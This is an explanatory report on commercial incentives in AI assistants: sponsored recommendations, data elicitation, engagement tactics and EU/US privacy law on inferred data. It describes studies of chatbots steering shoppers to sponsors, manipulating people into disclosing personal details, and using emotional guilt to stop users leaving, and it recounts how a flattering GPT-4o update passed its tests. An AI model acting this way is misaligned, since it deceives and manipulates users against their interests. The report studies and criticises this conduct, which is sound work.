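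When Li instructed the first model to ask questions of this kind, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70% across 40 simulated cases. The share didn't change when the instruction only mentioned that the platform would benefit and asked the model to stay helpful. The test shows that recommendations can be biased even when the sponsor is hidden from the recommending model, though a mild incentive doesn't automatically produce bias. The shoppers were simulated and the products followed one simple template, so the 30-point rise is weak evidence of what happens in real shops.

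Assistants increasingly look things up through services run by other companies, such as a shop's product search. Many of these services use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 101,363 open servers that use it and found evidence of advertising on 579, or about 0.6%. Of the 6,499 ads they examined, only 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored.

Of these routes, this is the only one where researchers have observed ads in real use, though they are still rare. A shop can mix paid products into its results, and the assistant may recommend one without mentioning the payment, even if the company that runs the assistant sells no ads. Pouryousef and colleagues measured what the servers returned, not what assistants then told users. They propose that each paid item carry a standard marker so that the app can label it as paid regardless of what the model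 writes.

### Has anyone checked a real assistant?

Before ChatGPT had any ads, speculation was rampant among users who believed they had seen paid placements in its answers, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (Schneier on Security, January 2026). Their suspicion is not evidence of bias, since a model can mention a well-known brand simply because its training text does. Users who notice no bias may also be wrong, because most of the participants whom a chatbot steered in Salvi and colleagues' study noticed nothing.

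Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, the study by Lurie and colleagues described earlier. That study confirmed what OpenAI says about where ads appear, but an answer can be biased even when the ad below it is placed correctly.

The test suggested earlier, comparing answers to free users with and without ads, would need a large sample. Suppose ChatGPT recommends one advertiser's product in 20% of answers to free users who have switched ads off. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a researcher would need about 1,100 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among users with ads on, and about 25,600 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 21%. Lurie and colleagues collected over 127,000 conversations, so outside researchers could run even the larger test.

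## Incentives to keep users talking and disclosing

An assistant can serve its provider's interests over the user's without recommending anything. Its questions or tone may lead people to disclose more about themselves (elicitation), which gives the provider more material for ads, memory and training. It may also keep people talking, bring them back more often, or remember so much about them that they are reluctant to leave.

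Useful assistants do all of this too. An assistant has to ask about a budget before it can recommend a laptop, and people return to tools that help them. The behavior becomes a problem when it continues after the user has stopped benefiting. Even a company without ads can have reasons to let that happen.

### Questions that draw out personal details

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, measured how much a chatbot could learn if someone designed it to collect personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models with four ways of behaving:

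- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
- The direct one openly asked for personal information throughout the chat.
- The helpful one dealt with the user's request first and then asked.
- The empathetic one also sympathized, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

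The direct and helpful chatbots obtained the most information and did not differ significantly from each other. The empathetic one obtained less than either, but significantly more than the ordinary one. It asked for personal details about as often as the direct and helpful chatbots, yet participants saw it as less of a privacy risk and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

Participants also seem to have lied less to the empathetic chatbot. Zhan and colleagues compared some participants' answers with their records on the recruitment site and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbots and only four to the empathetic one. A company that wanted accurate profiles might therefore prefer an empathetic chatbot to a direct one, even if the empathetic one collected fewer answers.

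People were also much more likely to disclose personal information in conversation than on a form. Of those offered a more personalized chat in return for filling in their details, 24% disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot designed to ask for personal information. People mostly gave their age, hobbies and country, and were less forthcoming about health or income.

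The participants were paid volunteers in a single short chat, so the study doesn't show what people reveal to an assistant they use every day. The researchers also had to work around the models' safeguards against collecting personal information, which a provider would not have to do with its own model.

Li's stress test shows how a company could use a single one-sided question to favor a sponsor. When a model asked such questions, 12 of the 40 simulated shoppers ended up with a worse product than they would have after a neutral question, and none ended up with a better one.

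An auditor could easily miss this. A language model that was not told who the sponsor was reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although in five of them the shopper's loss exceeded the test's tolerance. In the headphones example, a shopper who cares most about comfort would give the same answer as one who cares most about sound, so the transcript doesn't show which pair would suit them. The model did detect the problem when it assessed whether the question had covered the main trade-off, so an audit of a shopping assistant needs to examine its questions as well as its recommendations.

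Neither study shows that a commercial assistant behaves this way, and no public study appears to have found a major assistant trained to extract personal data for ads. Researchers could look for signs of such training by switching ads on and off in ChatGPT and comparing how often it asks personal questions that don't improve its answers.

Advertising makes each disclosure more valuable to a provider, but ad-free providers also benefit when users disclose more. Anthropic tells users that Claude's memory holds their projects, their preferences and the people and places in their lives. An assistant's memory becomes more useful to a subscriber as it holds more of this information, so the provider gains if its assistant asks for it.

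### Emotional replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. Some users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a last chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and more often in long ones.

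They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app by hand, looking for tactics such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be hurt, or hinting at something the user would miss.

| App | Ads | Paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
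| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Ads do not explain this pattern well. The two apps with the highest rates of manipulative replies carried ads, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five apps that sold extras. Replika and Character.ai carried no ads and still produced manipulative replies to more than a quarter of goodbyes. Flourish, which produced none, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from the effects of paid extras or a company's aims.

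The test also can't show that anyone planned these replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model may have learned dramatic farewells from fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, they stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other manipulative replies kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

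The hint worked largely by making people curious, while anger led people to send more messages, sometimes to object. Many stayed out of politeness. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave.

Advertising gives a company a stronger reason to prolong each conversation than subscriptions do, because an app can use the extra time to show another ad. A company that charges a flat subscription has to pay for the additional computing and gains only if the customer later renews or buys something, so its main incentive is to get people to come back. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and criticize it to others, so a subscription business could lose money by using them.

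### How a flattering model passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, more than nine months before ChatGPT carried ads, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

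Before releasing a model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares the results with the existing version's. It looks at ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and "usage patterns". One new model did well, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees who said that people in the test were more likely to come back every day to this version, called HH inside the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage numbers. It then went back to its March version, though Sam Altman's complaint about excessive flattery in "the last couple of" updates also covered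 that version.

These accounts show that ratings influenced how OpenAI trained the model, and that return visits influenced which version it chose. They do not show that OpenAI rewarded the model for long conversations. But choosing between versions can have a similar effect, because a company that chooses by return visits will pick a flattering model that brings people back over a more honest one that doesn't. By Anthropic's argument about ads, choosing by ad revenue would have the same result. OpenAI was selling subscriptions when this happened.

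Hill and Valentino-DeVries report on a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use it more, but a company should not treat frequent use as proof that users benefit.

### Do providers optimize for time spent?

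In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It repeated the commitment on time spent in its advertising principles. In October 2025, it added guidance for its models against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

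Under the policy, OpenAI can still track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The company expects people who find the assistant helpful to "subscribe for the long haul". But HH did well on daily returns, so this measure had already failed to distinguish a helpful assistant from a flattering one.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This target does not break OpenAI's promise about time spent, but it puts pressure on employees to make the assistant harder to stop using.

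On March 16, 2026, five weeks after the ad test began, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These resemble the hint that kept people longest in the companion experiment. The update is consistent with OpenAI's policy, although the teasers were still appearing more than seven months after the company announced that policy. OpenAI did not explain why the model produced them. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal test results and its reasons for each release to check whether the time users spend affects its choice of models.

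Grok's provider pursued engagement more openly. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Two people familiar with meetings where it was discussed described the measure. The Post also obtained instructions telling Grok's companion characters to use emotion to hold users' attention. One character was supposed to be jealous and possessive. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

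Grok had no documented ad product as of May 2026, so a company can evidently care about how many seconds people use its chatbot without selling ads in it. But Grok also runs inside X, a social network that sells advertising, so it is an imperfect example of an ad-free business.

Competition may have mattered more than advertising at OpenAI too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman told employees to delay several projects, including ads, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore already preparing to sell ads while it was trying to increase use, and a larger audience would make those ads more valuable. The available evidence can't separate this motive from the wish to sell subscriptions and keep up with rivals. An ad-free pledge removes one of these motives, but a company can still choose its models by how often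 subscribers return.

### Taking memories to another assistant

An assistant's memory of its users can keep them from switching to one they would otherwise prefer. Suppose a rival charges Alice $4 a month less, but she would need six hours to give it the information her current assistant has stored about her. If she values her time at $20 an hour, switching costs her $120, which she would take 30 months to recover through the lower price. Until then, her current provider can charge her a little more, or show her more ads, without losing her.

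Providers have an incentive to retain users under any business model. The incentive is most direct for subscriptions, because a customer who stays keeps paying, but a provider that sells ads also loses future revenue when someone leaves. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* observes that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory and their old conversations. It is not known how many stay for this reason.

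Since early 2026, companies that want to attract their rivals' users have made switching easier. On March 2, Anthropic gave free users access to a tool for importing memories into Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). The user asks the old assistant to list all its saved memories about her and pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says this takes less than a minute, in which case Alice would start saving money almost immediately.

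Google announced a similar tool for Gemini on March 26. People can also upload their full chat history from another provider as a ZIP file, then search and continue the old conversations (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). At launch, Google did not offer the tools to business accounts, to people under 18, or in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

Users can move some data out of an assistant more easily than other data. Anthropic provides instructions for exporting and importing Claude's memory. Users can also download their account data, but Anthropic does not let them load it into another personal Claude account. An exported memory list is the old assistant's summary, so it may leave things out, contain mistakes or mix inferences with facts the user stated. If Alice's list includes a guess that she is chronically ill, she may pass it to the new provider as a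 fact.

Importing a memory also gives the new provider a ready-made profile of Alice, while the old one keeps its copy until she deletes it. A tool that helps her switch providers can therefore leave both companies with information about her health.

Google launched its import tools in some countries before others, so researchers could measure how much a chatbot's memory of its users keeps them from switching. If many more people moved to Gemini in countries with the tools than in countries without them, after accounting for earlier trends and other differences between the countries, that would suggest that having to start over had kept people from leaving their old chatbot.

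## What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with information about people. It applies to every chatbot provider with users in the EU, whether or not the provider shows ads. In a hypothetical case, Clara, who lives in Spain, asks a chatbot over three weeks about nausea, folic acid and moving to an apartment with a second bedroom. She never mentions a pregnancy, but the provider's software infers that she is probably pregnant. The provider would like to use that inference to show her ads for strollers.

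### Is the inference personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Clara's messages qualify because the provider stores them under her account. For years, it was less clear whether the conclusion about her also qualified. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that the legal analysis of a residence application was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments.

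In a 2023 case about a credit agency, the Court said that personal data also include what a company works out by processing other data, such as someone's ability to pay. A record in Clara's account that she is probably pregnant is the same kind of information, even if she isn't.

### Is it special category data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from using special category data, which include data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Pregnancy is a health matter, but Clara never mentioned it, so whether the ban applies here depends on whether it covers inferred facts.

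The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) that the GDPR's protection of sensitive data extends to data from which sensitive information can be deduced. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations included the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The GDPR's wording left some room for doubt, because it refers to data "revealing" religion or politics but data "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" might suggest a more direct link. The CJEU rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's health status.

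*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose from a 2019 order in which Germany's competition authority objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps. The CJEU held that the ban applies even if the sensitive information is wrong, and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it. Clara's provider therefore also can't defend itself by arguing that she wasn't pregnant, or that it only wanted to sell strollers.

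The ban also protects people other than the user. If Clara's sister asks the chatbot what to buy for Clara's baby, and the provider can identify Clara, then Clara has the same protection even though she typed nothing. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a provider learns about Ben from Alice's chats. The ban partly addresses this problem, because Alice cannot consent to the use of Ben's health data.

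A provider gains little by arguing that its inferences about users are only probable. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for medicines are health data even when it is only likely that the customer will take them.

Under this broad reading, a strict regulator could treat whole chat histories as special category data, because a long history will almost always allow someone to deduce something about health, politics or religion. Providers would then need an Article 9 exception even to store them. This would apply to an assistant that remembers a user's pregnancy whether or not it sells ads. The Court left it to national judges to decide whether particular data reveal such facts, and they have not yet decided this for chatbots.

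### Which legal basis fits?

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. For special category data it needs an Article 9 exception as well.

| Possible justification | Test | Does it allow stroller ads based on Clara's inferred pregnancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The service cannot work without this use of the data | No |
| Legitimate interests | The company has a real interest, needs the data for it, and the user's rights do not outweigh it | No, because Article 9 has no such exception |
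| Consent | The user agrees freely and knows what she is agreeing to; for sensitive data, she must do so explicitly | Yes, within limits |
| Data already public | The user clearly chose to tell the general public | No, because her chats are private |

Contractual necessity is the weakest legal basis for advertising. The CJEU requires a use of data to be "objectively indispensable" to the service, and it doubted that even a social network's personalized content met this test. A chatbot can answer a question about folic acid without choosing an ad, so ad targeting is unlikely to meet it.

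It is less clear whether companies can rely on legitimate interests for ads that involve no sensitive data. The GDPR recognizes that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest. But in the Meta case the Court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect personalized ads without their consent, even though the service was free, so their rights outweighed Meta's interest in funding it. The privacy group noyb concluded that the ruling basically allows companies in the EU to show personalized ads only to users who freely consent.

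A company could argue for a narrower reading of the ruling. The Court also stressed how much data Meta collected and how much of people's online activity it monitored, and a chatbot that uses only its own conversations collects less. That argument has some force, but it addresses only part of the Court's reasoning. People who ask a chatbot for advice probably expect personalized ads even less than people who scroll through a social network.

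In Clara's case, consent is the provider's only realistic option. She must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and the provider has to prove that she agreed. A general "yes" to personalized ads is unlikely to be explicit consent to ads based on a pregnancy that the provider has inferred. If the provider asks her specifically about pregnancy, it reveals what it has inferred. If it asks every user in advance about health inferences, many will presumably refuse.

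The same court also accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could justify data use on Meta's scale. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives legitimate interests as the basis for training its models on users' chats, so the same doubt applies to that training. It also applies to any ad-free provider that relies on this basis.

### What consent does not allow

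Even if Clara consented, the GDPR would limit how the provider could use her chats. A company must state why it collects data and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose (purpose limitation). It may process only the data it needs for the stated purpose (data minimization) and keep them only as long as it needs them (storage limitation).

Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who founded noyb, challenged Meta's use of his data for advertising. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and Meta argued that this allowed it to use related data for ads. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (2024), the Court held that a platform may not combine and analyze all the data it has about someone for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. It also held that his public statement did not permit Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, such as data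 from outside websites and apps. PPC Land notes that data minimization applies whatever the legal basis, so a company cannot use consent to avoid it.

The Court did not set a maximum number of months, but a limit is fairly easy to justify for a pregnancy. An ad for maternity clothes is useless after the due date, and could be cruel much earlier if Clara miscarries. A provider that can't say when it stops using such an inference would struggle to show that it keeps only what it needs.

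These limits depend on the purpose, so they do not necessarily require the provider to delete the chat. Clara may want to reread a conversation from two years ago, which gives the provider a reason to store it but not to search it for ads. A provider that sets no time limit on storing ordinary chats would therefore still need one on using them for advertising.

### Can Clara see, correct or stop it?

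The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, move it to another company, and object to its use. In 2019 the Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that these rights are so much weaker for inferences that the law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data.

They argue that European law controls what a company collects much better than what it concludes. When someone asks to see an inference, the company can claim that disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU had also said repeatedly that data protection law does not exist to make evaluations of people accurate, so anyone who wants to challenge an evaluation has to find another law that covers the case.

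Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing them, Clara's provider would have to explain:

1. why questions to a chatbot are an acceptable basis for guessing at a pregnancy;
2. why a pregnancy is an acceptable and relevant thing to know when choosing ads;
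3. whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Clara could then challenge the inference if the explanation was unreasonable. An accuracy requirement would be useful in practice, because the model in Zaman and Garimella's study placed nobody over 45 in the right age group. What counts as an acceptable basis is harder to settle, because a provider and a regulator could agree on all the facts and still disagree about it. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the proposal also has to fit with trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business.

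Later rulings have dealt with part of their criticism. They wrote that the GDPR protected people poorly against sensitive inferences, and the Lithuanian and Meta judgments have since made that protection much stronger. The credit agency ruling makes it hard to deny that Clara may ask for inferences about herself. The Court went further in 2025, after a phone company turned down an Austrian customer because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a company claiming a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh the claim.

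That last ruling concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a phone contract can have such an effect, but showing them a stroller ad normally would not.

Correcting an inference is difficult. If the software gave Clara a 70% chance of being pregnant and she was not, the provider can reply that 70% was a fair estimate. She can have the inference deleted, but the provider may draw it again from the same chats. The right to take data elsewhere covers data Clara provided, which regulators have read as excluding a company's inferences.

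Objecting to the use of personal data for direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, works better because the company has to stop and can't weigh its own interests against the person's. But Clara won't use any of these rights unless she suspects that something is happening, and the law doesn't require a provider to justify an inference to her before using it.

### The ban on sensitive ads, and where it stops

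The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, contains two stricter rules. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling that uses special category data, and they may not show any ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Neither rule has an exception for consent. Facebook and Instagram therefore could not show Clara stroller ads based on an inferred pregnancy, even if she agreed.

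These two bans cover online platforms, which are services that store what users post and spread it to the public. A chatbot that talks with each user privately does not obviously fit that description, so the most specific European rule against ads like Clara's may not apply to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT has new duties under the DSA because the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. This category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to PPC Land (2026). The DSA treats search engines and platforms as different kinds of service, so the designation does not by itself extend the two advertising bans to ChatGPT.

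The designation may matter more for checking OpenAI's promises. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its advertising system, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It must also publish a searchable archive of ads, which under the DSA has to include the main criteria used to target each ad. Outsiders might therefore learn whether a stroller company had asked for "expectant parents", but they would be less likely to learn which users the system had placed in that group on its own. The duties start in January 2027.

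The audits may not cover all of ChatGPT. The Commission based the designation on search, but many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, the audits could miss many of the conversations in which people reveal the most.

### OpenAI's terms for Europe

OpenAI rewrote its European policy on August 24, 2026, shortly before it extended ads to 31 European countries. People without a more expensive plan have three options.

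| Option | What OpenAI uses to choose ads | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Current and past chats, reactions to earlier ads, information from advertisers, account and device data | Consent |
| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day and type of device | Legitimate interests |
| No ads, on the free plan with tighter limits | Nothing | None needed |

OpenAI states in this policy that it uses past chats for ads when personalization is available and switched on. It was not initially offering personalized ads in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland, which explains why press accounts seem to contradict each other. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that earlier chats play no part, "at least not yet", which is what users could expect at the launch.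 Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, objected that this is true only of generic ads, which is correct under the policy's terms. OpenAI has thus reserved the right to use past chats with consent before making much use of it in Europe.

OpenAI has also loosened its terms. According to Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*, OpenAI said on June 2 that it would show ads only to people who had opted in and would rely on consent instead of legitimate interests. Twelve weeks later it adopted legitimate interests for generic ads.

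OpenAI justifies this by citing its interest in making AI accessible to everyone and advertisers' interest in reaching people who may want their products. The argument is stronger than Meta's because a generic ad doesn't require a record of the user's past. Someone who asks about mattresses on a service with ads can reasonably expect to see a mattress ad.

The law is harder to apply when the current question is itself revealing. Suppose Clara asks which stroller folds smallest, and OpenAI shows a generic stroller ad beneath the answer. She might be buying a present, but if her question allows OpenAI to infer a pregnancy, the Court's broad reading could make it special category data, and then legitimate interests are not a sufficient legal basis. OpenAI avoids the clearest cases by keeping ads away from conversations about personal health. Nobody has decided whether a shopping question like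 Clara's belongs among those cases.

Memory creates a similar problem, because a reply in the current chat can repeat something Clara said in an earlier one. On its general help page, OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" only among the data for personalized ads, which suggests it doesn't use them for generic ads. The European policy refers only to the "context of the current chat".

### Meta's "consent or pay"

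Much of the law on free consent comes from Meta's attempts to avoid asking users for it. Meta first argued that personalized ads were part of its contract with users. After European regulators rejected this, it claimed legitimate interests instead in spring 2023, as noyb recounts, and the CJEU rejected that basis in July. That November, Meta had Europeans choose between agreeing to personalized ads and paying about €10 a month for a version without ads.

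Meta could cite the CJEU's judgment, which said that users who refuse consent must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta's defenders say that somebody has to pay for the service, and that the Court evidently accepted this. Critics reply that consent is not freely given if refusing costs €120 a year, and that only people with money to spare would keep their privacy.

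In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, found that large platforms offering only these two options would usually fail to obtain valid consent. It urged them to consider adding a free version with ads that use less personal data. A year later the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. By then Meta had added less personalized ads, and in December 2025 it agreed to give EU users a clearer choice between those and its more personalized ads.

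OpenAI's terms resemble what the regulators asked for. A person who refuses personalization keeps the same plan and sees generic ads. OpenAI also offers a free version without ads, which Meta did not, but that version has tighter limits, so it is hard to call it equivalent.

OpenAI's position therefore depends heavily on generic ads. If a court decided that generic ads also required consent, anyone who refused both kinds of ads would have to accept a worse service or pay for a more expensive plan. That would be close to the choice Meta offered in 2023.

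### Fines, and a fine that disappeared

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has taken the strongest action against a chatbot provider. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT in Italy after a breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform users properly, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

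On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a civil court, annulled the whole decision. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains that Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority by the time of the fine. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office when the Italian investigation began. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, quoted by PPC Land, point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

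The annulment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's practices were legal, but it does show a weakness in enforcement. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company under investigation in one country can have the case moved by opening its main office in another.

The 2023 ban on ChatGPT had more effect than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with getting OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduce age checks within weeks. But it also describes a "near-total absence of formal enforcement" against generative AI, with Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as a notable exception. The law may also discourage some practices without any fine, since Meta left the EU out when it began using AI chats to choose ads.

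A rough calculation shows why the chance of enforcement matters. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The maximum would be $1.6 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion, which is close to OpenAI's annualized figure in July. If profiles are worth between 5 and 29 cents per user per year, as estimated earlier, 159.1 million EU users would bring in $8 million to $46 million a year. A 3% yearly chance of the maximum fine would outweigh even the higher figure. Fines of €15 million, with a good chance of being annulled, would not.

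No European regulator or court appears to have ruled on chatbot ads yet. The ads have been running in most EU countries only since late August. noyb's best-known complaints about ChatGPT concern false statements. In 2024 it complained to Austria's regulator about invented information, as Fortune (2024) reported. In 2025 it took up the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his sons, according to the Law Society of Ireland (2025). Both cases test whether people can correct what an AI system produces about them, which also matters for inferences. In its policy, OpenAI promises to consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

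### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. An earlier draft, leaked that month, would have limited special category data to information that directly reveals a sensitive fact. That would have largely undone the Lithuanian ruling and removed much of Clara's protection. The Commission dropped this narrower definition before publishing its proposal.

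The published version would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It would also create an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. These changes could make it easier for providers to train on chats. The exception would be a poor fit for stroller ads, because the provider wants to use the sensitive fact and isn't trying to remove it.

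Another change would narrow the definition of personal data for companies that cannot identify the person the data is about. The EU's data protection authorities opposed it in February 2026. The change would matter little for chats stored under a user's account, but more for the de-identified copies that providers keep for training. None of these amendments can take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

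### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, but not the DSA, so it has no equivalent of the ban on ads based on sensitive profiling. The three judgments that do most to protect Clara came after the UK left, so British courts may take them into account but don't have to follow them. Her case would come out similarly under the UK regulator's guidance, which treats an inference as special category data when a company draws it in order to treat someone differently.

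Under OpenAI's policy, its American company, not its Irish subsidiary, is responsible for British users, so the UK regulator can act without waiting for the Irish regulator. OpenAI's initial delay of personalized ads covers only the European Economic Area and Switzerland, not the UK.

A British case resembled Clara's situation. Tanya O'Carroll, a campaigner, noticed in 2017 that Facebook was showing her ads about babies before she had told people she was pregnant. She later sued Meta, arguing that she had a right to object because targeted ads are direct marketing, and the regulator supported her. In March 2025 Meta settled and agreed to stop using her data to target ads at her, so no court ruled on whether other users can demand the same.

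## What the law allows in the United States and elsewhere

If Clara lived in the United States, no general federal privacy law would stop a chatbot provider from inferring that she was pregnant and showing her ads for strollers. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries. According to *Opinion No. 20-303*, by California's attorney general and a deputy (Bonta and Lee, 2022), the main ones cover health care providers and insurers, financial institutions, and services that collect data from children under 13. The health law that restricts how Clara's doctor may use or share the fact that she feels sick generally doesn't apply to a chatbot provider that learns the same thing from her.

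For most other companies, the main federal protection is the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC acts against broken promises much more often than against profiling itself, because deception is usually easier to prove. The agency can compare what a company said with what it did. To show that an inference is unfair, it has to prove that the inference harmed people who may not know it exists.

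OpenAI has promised never to sell users' data, so the FTC could sue if it did. The agency could also sue Anthropic if Claude secretly carried ads, but Anthropic could openly withdraw its pledge against ads without deceiving anyone. Because this approach holds companies to their own promises, it gives them a reason to promise little. SpaceXSI has made fewer promises, and its terms let it use what people type into Grok for any purpose.

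### Changing the terms later

In February 2024 the FTC warned in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started training AI on data it had already collected, or sharing that data with others, and told users only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) describes the agency's earlier case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The FTC charged it with changing its policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data.

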